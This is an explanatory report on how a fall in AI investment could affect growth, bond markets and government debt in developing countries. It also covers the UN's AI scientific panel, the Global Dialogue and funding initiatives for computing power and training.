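Some of the money also returns to the companies that invest it. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which promises to buy $15 billion of its chips. The chipmaker can then expect higher sales, and the AI company can show lenders that it has secured the chips it needs. But if the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

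Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, count 14 circular AI deals since 2023. The companies funded through these deals received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and committed to $1.4 trillion in future payments. The commitments exceed the funding by $450 billion, which has to come from customers or new investors. Trouble at a few of these companies would reduce the revenue others expect from them, the value of their shares and the value of their debt. Wu, an IMF official, calls this a "triple whammy", according to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

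Circular deals can be sensible. Suppliers have long lent to their customers, and this works well as long as the final demand is real. In April the IMF thought these arrangements posed only a modest threat to financial stability. By October it ranked an AI-driven correction among the three most prominent risks to financial markets, alongside a jump in government bond yields and cyberattacks.

### From share prices to American growth

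People who lose money on shares usually cut their spending by a few cents for each dollar lost. If Americans lost $10 trillion and spent three cents less for each dollar lost, consumption would fall by $300 billion, or about 1 per cent of American GDP. Rich households own most of the shares, but the IMF expects a fall in share or house prices to hurt low-income households disproportionately. Lost jobs would probably be the main reason, since these households own few shares. Household debt has fallen in recent years, which makes a repeat of the 2008 mortgage crisis less likely.

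A crash would also make it harder for AI companies to raise money, so they would build less. The harm to American growth is easy to overestimate because GDP excludes imports. When a company spends $100 million on servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and American GDP hardly changes.

AI investment helped the American economy in 2025 but was not enough to prevent a slowdown. Growth slowed to an annual rate of 0.5 per cent in the fourth quarter because of a government shutdown, even though technology spending remained strong, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The IMF forecasts American growth of 2.3 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027, supported by consumers, government budgets and technology, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

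Because American technology companies import some of their AI equipment, foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss if those companies cut spending. Suppose the largest companies cut their $750 billion of planned spending by a third, and half of the cancelled orders were for imported equipment. American producers would lose $125 billion in sales, about 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP. Foreign suppliers would lose the same amount, but their economies are much smaller. They would also struggle to find other buyers, because the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

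Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia have gained most from selling to the boom and would lose most this way. Thailand would lose less than its export figures suggest, because its exports contain many imported parts. The American slowdown would also affect poorer countries outside the supply chain, for example through remittances. Migrant workers sent $699.9 billion home to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than those countries received in foreign direct investment and aid combined. The United Nations reports that remittances from the United States are worth 23.1 per cent of GDP in El Salvador and 21.1 per cent in Honduras. If they fell by a tenth, Salvadoran families would lose the equivalent of 2.3 per cent of GDP. Remittances have usually held up well in recessions, though, because migrants tend to cut their own spending first.

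Without AI investment, the world economy would have little to support its growth. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that this investment is offsetting much of the damage from the oil shock, while more countries are falling behind and becoming vulnerable to debt. Kurtenbach writes that, by the IMF's calculation, 32 countries now account for 95 per cent of global growth, compared with 54 in April. The IMF's forecast of 3.4 per cent growth in 2027 assumes that AI demand will moderate, but not that it will collapse.

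### Why investors would sell African bonds

A fund that loses money on AI shares may have to sell bonds issued by a government that has nothing to do with AI. If the fund bought the shares with borrowed money, its lender can demand more cash when prices fall. The fund then sells whatever it can sell quickly, and it may find buyers more easily for a Brazilian or Kenyan bond than for a stake in a half-built data centre.

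Much of this borrowing takes place outside ordinary banks. Pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and other non-bank institutions hold nearly three-quarters of financial assets in the United States, according to the United Nations. They are still closely tied to banks, since they receive about 9 per cent of American and European bank loans. In the IMF's latest stress test, which combines an AI-led fall in shares with higher energy prices and bond yields, the world's banks remain resilient overall. But banks with 22 per cent of global banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year ago, Vamvakidis and Wu report. Banks short of capital lend less, and risky foreign borrowers are often among the first they drop.

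Foreign non-bank investors in emerging markets also react more strongly to global risk than local investors do, according to the IMF. Some use the *carry trade*, borrowing cheaply in one currency and lending at a higher rate in another. An investor might borrow yen at 1 per cent and buy bonds paying 9 per cent in a developing country's currency. That earns 8 per cent a year if exchange rates do not change, but a 10 per cent fall in the local currency wipes out more than a year's profit. When investors fear such a fall, many sell at once, which causes the currency to drop.

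A weaker currency makes the government's dollar debts harder to repay. Dollars may also become harder to get, because borrowing foreign currency costs more when investors rush to safer assets, according to InvestorDaily's *IMF flags tech boom, repricing threats rising*.

The UN report gives one figure for these effects. Citing the IMF, it says that a surge in American financial volatility could increase the volatility of emerging-market bond yields by about 30 per cent within four months. Volatility measures how much yields move up and down, so a yield that usually changed by 0.10 percentage points a day would change by about 0.13 points instead. It does not mean that a government paying 8 per cent would have to pay 10.4 per cent. Investors usually want higher returns for holding bonds whose prices swing more, but the report does not estimate how much higher. The figure also describes emerging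 markets, whereas many of the least developed countries have hardly any bonds that foreigners trade.

The war in the Middle East provided a partial test in 2026. Share prices fell and bond yields rose from late February, and the IMF found that emerging-market assets were hit hardest, especially in countries that import commodities. Yet the initial losses were modest, and markets kept working. In October the gap between bond yields in developing and advanced economies was still fairly small, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. The small gap is a reassuring sign that developing countries can cope with a shock, but it also means that investors are demanding little extra return for the risk and could demand much more. The war also used up some of the reserves that governments would need in another shock.

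### What dearer borrowing would cost

African governments were paying a lot to borrow before the war. The average interest rate, or coupon, on the bonds they sold in dollars and other major currencies rose from 4.8 per cent in 2024 to 6.4 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to the United Nations. On a $1 billion bond, that is an extra $16 million a year. The average gives every bond equal weight, so part of the rise may have come from riskier governments selling more bonds. In October 2025 Angola had to offer yields of 9.25 per cent for five years and 10.125 per cent for ten, and Kenya offered 7.875 per cent for seven years and 8.8 per cent for twelve.

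Interest took up 29.9 per cent of African government revenue in 2025, compared with 5.8 per cent in East Asia. The same increase in interest costs therefore does far more harm in Africa. The table shows what would happen if total interest payments rose by a fifth and revenue did not change.

| Interest as a share of government revenue, per cent | 2025 | After a rise of a fifth | Revenue lost, percentage points |
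|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 5.8 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| All developing countries | 11.9 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| Least developed countries | 19.3 | 23.2 | 3.9 |
| Africa | 29.9 | 35.9 | 6.0 |

These averages give larger economies more weight, so a few heavily indebted countries such as Egypt can raise the African figure a lot. They also combine foreign and domestic debt, though a fall in American shares would affect foreign debt most directly.

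A brief crash would not raise total interest payments by a fifth, because most existing debt has fixed rates. Consider a government with $10 billion of revenue and $40 billion of debt at 7.5 per cent, which pays $3 billion a year in interest. It has to replace a tenth of its debt each year. If new borrowing becomes 2 percentage points dearer, the extra cost after one year is

$4 billion × 0.02 = $80 million

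or 0.8 per cent of revenue. If rates stay that high for five years, the extra cost reaches $400 million a year, or 4 per cent of revenue, which could pay for a good many teachers and nurses. How long a crash lasts therefore matters more to most governments than how far shares fall at first.

The exception is a government with a large bond due when nobody wants to lend to it. After American interest rates rose in 2022, governments in sub-Saharan Africa sold hardly any new dollar bonds until Ivory Coast returned to the market in January 2024. Ghana defaulted during those two years. Countries with few other options may turn to less transparent loans, which the IMF warns could make it harder for them to return to the bond market later.

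Borrowing more from domestic banks is also risky, because if the government cannot pay, its banks may fail too. In the weakest emerging economies, government debt in local currency has grown from 15 per cent of banks' assets before the pandemic to 20 per cent, according to the IMF. The IMF estimates that if banks lost 40 per cent on their domestic government debt, the banking systems of nearly half of the lower-rated and unrated emerging countries would need new capital.

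The AI boom may already be raising borrowing costs for these governments, even without a crash. AI companies have been selling so many bonds that they may be competing with governments for investors' money. Higher bond yields in advanced economies have probably pushed up yields in emerging markets too. If Jefferson is right that data-centre spending adds to American inflation, the Federal Reserve has another reason to keep interest rates high. Oil prices and government deficits probably affect borrowing costs more than AI does.

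### Could a crash also help?

If the boom raises borrowing costs, its end might lower them. AI companies would sell fewer bonds, and central banks would probably cut interest rates. During 2001, as the dot-com boom collapsed, the Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5 to 1.75 per cent. Weaker demand would also reduce oil prices, helping the many poor countries that import fuel.

Central banks have less room to cut interest rates now. The IMF expects global inflation of 4.7 per cent in 2026, and it expects US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to stay above 2 per cent until mid-2028, according to Xinhua. Rate cuts also do not help all borrowers equally. In a panic, investors buy US government bonds and sell riskier ones, so borrowing costs can rise for Angola even as they fall for the United States.

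The dot-com crash did little obvious damage to the poorest countries. Taiwan and Singapore, which exported electronics, went into recession in 2001, and Malaysia barely grew, but sub-Saharan Africa's economy as a whole kept growing. This is the best historical evidence against the UN's fear that a fall in technology shares would spread everywhere, but it is weaker than it looks because hardly any government in the region apart from South Africa was then selling dollar bonds to foreign investors. Governments that have started selling them since then have access to more money, but they are also directly exposed to changes in investor sentiment on Wall Street.

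That crash also left behind fibre-optic cables that companies had laid expecting much more traffic. Bankrupt owners sold them cheaply, and the low price of international connections helped India's software and outsourcing companies grow. An AI crash might leave cheap computing capacity for businesses in Lagos or Dhaka to rent. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas those cables lasted for decades, so the benefit would probably not last long.

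## What does the UN propose, and what has been done?

The UN's economists propose remedies for the inequality that AI may cause, but they don't estimate what any of them would cost. They rely on two new UN bodies that can inform governments and bring them together but cannot regulate AI or pay for computers. Several schemes to help poorer countries with AI began in 2026, though most of the money is still a target or a proposal.

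### The remedies and who would pay for them

In one sentence in chapter I, the United Nations lists the investments that could make growth from AI more inclusive, "especially in developing economies". A later passage on jobs adds a little about retraining and social protection. The UN hardly explains how each remedy would work, so some of the aims below are inferences.

| Remedy | What it should change | Who should act |
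|---|---|---|
| Workforce skills | More people can use AI, and those who lose work can move to other jobs | "Countries" |
| Social protection | People have an income while they adjust | "Countries" |
| Digital infrastructure | More people and firms can get online and use AI | Nobody named |
| Competitive markets | AI suppliers cannot keep most of the benefit through high prices | Nobody named |
| Data governance and cybersecurity | People and firms can trust digital services with their data | Nobody named |
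| International cooperation | Gaps in productivity and income between countries narrow | Two UN bodies, for evidence and discussion only |

The evidence is strongest for skills and digital infrastructure. World Bank estimates suggest that poorer countries gain less from AI mainly because fewer of their people and firms use it.

Social protection may become harder to afford just as more people need it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), one of the two UN bodies, points out that a shift of income from labour to capital could cause trouble for governments that rely on taxing labour. Suppose a government taxes wages at 20 per cent and profits at 10 per cent. If AI moves $10 billion a year from wages to profits, the government loses $1 billion a year in tax. The profits may also leave the country if they belong to a foreign company.

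Few governments can do much about competition in AI. The scientific panel says that a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at some steps in making AI chips. Examples are ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC. A regulator in Dhaka can stop local phone companies from overcharging for mobile data, which would help people use AI, but it can't create a rival to TSMC. Regulators in Washington, Brussels and Beijing have much more influence over the leading companies, but the UN's economists don't ask them to do anything specific.

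They are more specific about bias in hiring, recommending that employers and developers check training data, make algorithms fairer and keep people involved in decisions. For data centres, they want more renewable energy, better-planned locations and more public data on electricity use. They give no cost for these measures either.

### Fewer strategies and less aid

In 2023, 64 per cent of developed countries had a national AI strategy, compared with 30 per cent of all developing countries and 12 per cent (five or six) of the least developed countries. These figures, which the UN's economists took from UNCTAD, are probably too low now, since many governments began to take AI seriously only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

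A strategy is also weak evidence of readiness. A government can publish one without connecting any schools to the internet, and people can start using chatbots whether or not their government has a plan. The figures better indicate which governments have staff who can work on AI. UNCTAD also found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

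Money is the bigger problem. Aid from the main group of rich donor countries fell by 9 per cent in 2024 and by an estimated 9 to 17 per cent in 2025, according to the United Nations. Since

0.91 × 0.91 = 0.83 and 0.91 × 0.83 = 0.76

aid in 2025 was between 17 and 24 per cent lower than in 2023. Eleven donors that provided three-quarters of all aid in 2024, including the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, have announced cuts for 2025–2027.

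The poorest countries lost the most. Aid that donors gave directly to the least developed countries fell by an estimated 13 to 25 per cent in 2025, and such aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by an estimated 16 to 28 per cent. Aid for education may have fallen by about a fifth between 2023 and 2025. These cuts have little to do with AI, but they take money away from the schools and public services that people need to benefit from it.

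Development banks such as the World Bank have filled part of the gap. They paid out a record $84.9 billion in loans and $7.8 billion in grants in 2024. Governments encouraged them to triple their lending capacity at a UN conference in Seville in 2025. But governments have to repay the loans, and African governments already spend a large share of their revenue on interest. A loan for a power line can pay for itself if the line leads to more economic activity, but a loan for social protection is harder to repay this way.

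### What the scientific panel can do

The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel in August 2025 to give all governments a common account of the evidence on AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from every region and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

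The panel must publish a report every year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It is not allowed to study military uses of AI. Its role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026), so it cannot make rules for companies or governments. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel also does not recommend policies, because its co-chairs think that would politicise its work. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, have supported the panel with money or services.

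The panel's members had only about three months to write their preliminary report, which came out on 1 July 2026. They expect to publish their first full report in 2027.

On inequality, the paper is about as cautious as chapter I of the UN report. It says that unequal use and development of AI "may even reinforce" existing inequalities, and it calls the distribution of the gains the main unresolved question. It also says that AI may narrow the gap between strong and weak performers at the same task while widening the gaps between firms, regions and countries, and between capital and labour.

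Their figures on computing power are better evidence of concentration than the UN report's figures on spending, because they show where the machines are. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared 10 per cent. The figures leave out clusters that researchers don't know about, so they could understate China's share, but a larger Chinese share would not give poorer countries more computing power.

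The panel also admits that research on AI's economic effects is concentrated in the United States and Europe, in large firms and in formal jobs, so the findings may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live. This gap in the evidence is serious because the warning is largely about poor countries.

The panel is too confident in inferring that institutions matter from the difference between two studies. One found that employment fell among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, while the other, in Denmark, found almost no effect on jobs or pay. The studies used different methods and looked at different groups of workers, so they could have reached different results even if American and Danish institutions were the same. The panel could still be right, which would support the UN's case for social protection.

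In the press release for the preliminary report (United Nations, 2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the unequal effects of AI "independently verified". This goes too far, because the panel's members reviewed existing research and ran no studies of their own. They also used some of the same sources as the UN's economists, such as Stanford's AI Index and the payroll study of young workers, so their agreement with the economists adds only a little evidence for the UN's warning.

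### What the Global Dialogue produced

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where the governments of all UN member states can discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its purpose, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to exchange good practice and encourage common approaches.

Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants in total, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw growing agreement:

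- AI could do a lot for development if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh the benefits against the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, internet access, data and skills still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of AI's development and use.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

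Few governments, if any, would disagree with any of these. On inequality, the co-chairs noted calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, but these calls do not commit anyone to pay for it. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for the missing financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

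In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the meeting, governments were the only group to put help with skills and capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. Some of the experts who discussed the results with Tanner and colleagues in July thought the session gave governments in the global South their first real chance to influence how the world governs AI. Others found it abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

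### Money for computing power and training

When he launched the Global Dialogue in New York in 2025, Guterres said that the UN's approach to AI rests on policy, science and capacity. The Dialogue deals with policy, and the scientific panel deals with science. The UN has made the least progress on capacity, which poorer countries want most. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI, and the panel thinks it may help, but in July it was still a proposal.

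One practical step was a network of AI training centres, which opened in Geneva on 5 July with the UN's support. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) reports that it has members from 19 countries and organisations, including Kenya, Ethiopia, India, Germany and the African Union. The members plan to develop courses together and make computing power and data more widely available. Fudan hosts the Chinese member and helped to found the network, so it has a reason to present it favourably. Its account mentions no budget, and without one the network could share course materials far more easily than computing power.

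The largest sum is the 10 billion in the name of the AI 10 Billion Initiative for Africa, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched in Nairobi in February 2026. The two organisations met in Abidjan in October to begin putting it into practice (UNDP, 2026). They will start with five countries and still have to raise money, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026).

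Even if the initiative raised $10 billion, that would be less than $7 for each person in Africa. The largest American technology companies will spend $10 billion on AI infrastructure about every five days this year, and Microsoft's pledge to India alone is larger. Training teachers or adapting a model to Swahili costs much less than building a leading model, so the comparison with American data centres is a little unfair. But $10 billion would not cover much if African governments also had to spend it on electricity and internet connections.

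The United States has offered some money through Pax Silica, a group it leads that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department plans three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money is for a system to speed shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. The system may help trade, but it will not provide computing power or training for poorer countries.

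### Should poorer countries build their own computing capacity?

The main argument for building is control. The scientific panel warns that countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services can gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. This risk became real in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, Lawfare reported in October. Many members of Pax Silica, a group of countries on good terms with Washington, have since wanted reassurance that they will keep their access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

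A country that builds its own data centre gets only part of this control, because it still needs foreign chips and has to replace them every few years. But if a foreign government stopped chip exports, the data centre would keep working for some time, whereas a company can cut off access to an online model within hours.

The main argument against building is cost, especially for small countries. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, or 43,800 hours. If it is busy all the time, each hour of use costs

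$30,000 ÷ 43,800 = $0.68

before electricity and staff. A country with few AI developers might keep it busy only a fifth of the time, and each useful hour then costs $3.42. It would be cheaper to rent a chip abroad from a company that keeps its machines busy with customers from many countries.

Neighbouring countries can reduce this waste by sharing a data centre. The panel thinks developing AI now takes so much money, data, energy and talent that countries may have to pool them. The difficulties are mostly political, because the members have to agree on which country hosts the data centre, who can use the chips first and whose law protects the medical records stored there. The host could also cut off its neighbours in a dispute, as a foreign supplier could.

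Using AI built elsewhere costs the least, and the World Bank recommends that most countries start with it. Open-weight models make this less risky, because a hospital can keep patient data locally and the developer can't withdraw the model. But the panel warns that anyone can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer has no way to detect or stop the misuse.

Countries that rely on foreign technology can still do some of the development and testing themselves. The panel describes an AI assistant in one country's national health app that assessed patients correctly 93 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a similar foreign system. Countries also need people who can test foreign models, which are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. A safety test designed in California may not cover a scam that uses mobile money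 in East Africa. Local developers and testers need some computing power, but they can rent it.

These strategies are too new to compare their results. For now, the least developed countries would probably do best to use existing AI and spend their scarce money on electricity, skills and local testing. Regional data centres make sense where several governments already have enough work for them. India and Brazil have a better case for building their own data centres, since they have enough users to keep the chips in use and would lose more if a foreign government cut off their access.

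### Which governments want the UN involved

The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The United Nations reports that 117 member states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

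The United States argued that the panel goes beyond the UN's mandate, according to Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. This complaint is surprising because the panel can only publish reports, although scientific reports can lead to rules later, as they have on climate change. Ukraine objected more narrowly to the Russian member's ties to state institutions, which are a reason to doubt that member's independence but not to reject a UN role.

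The United States attended the Dialogue, sending a White House adviser who spoke in favour of adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. It prefers to work through groups it leads, and in June it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

Developing countries mostly want the UN to do more. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would give them a fair part in governing AI. The European Union also supports the UN's work, but in Geneva it put more emphasis on independent science and on avoiding a race to the bottom.

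China backs the UN while building an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, but no Western country and few African ones took part. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe, some experts dismissed the organisation as mostly for show. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

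In Geneva, Guterres called for "locked-in access" to AI for developing countries. The UN has no computing power to give them, and about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States. Any guarantee of access to those clusters would therefore depend on American companies and the US government, which voted against the UN's panel.
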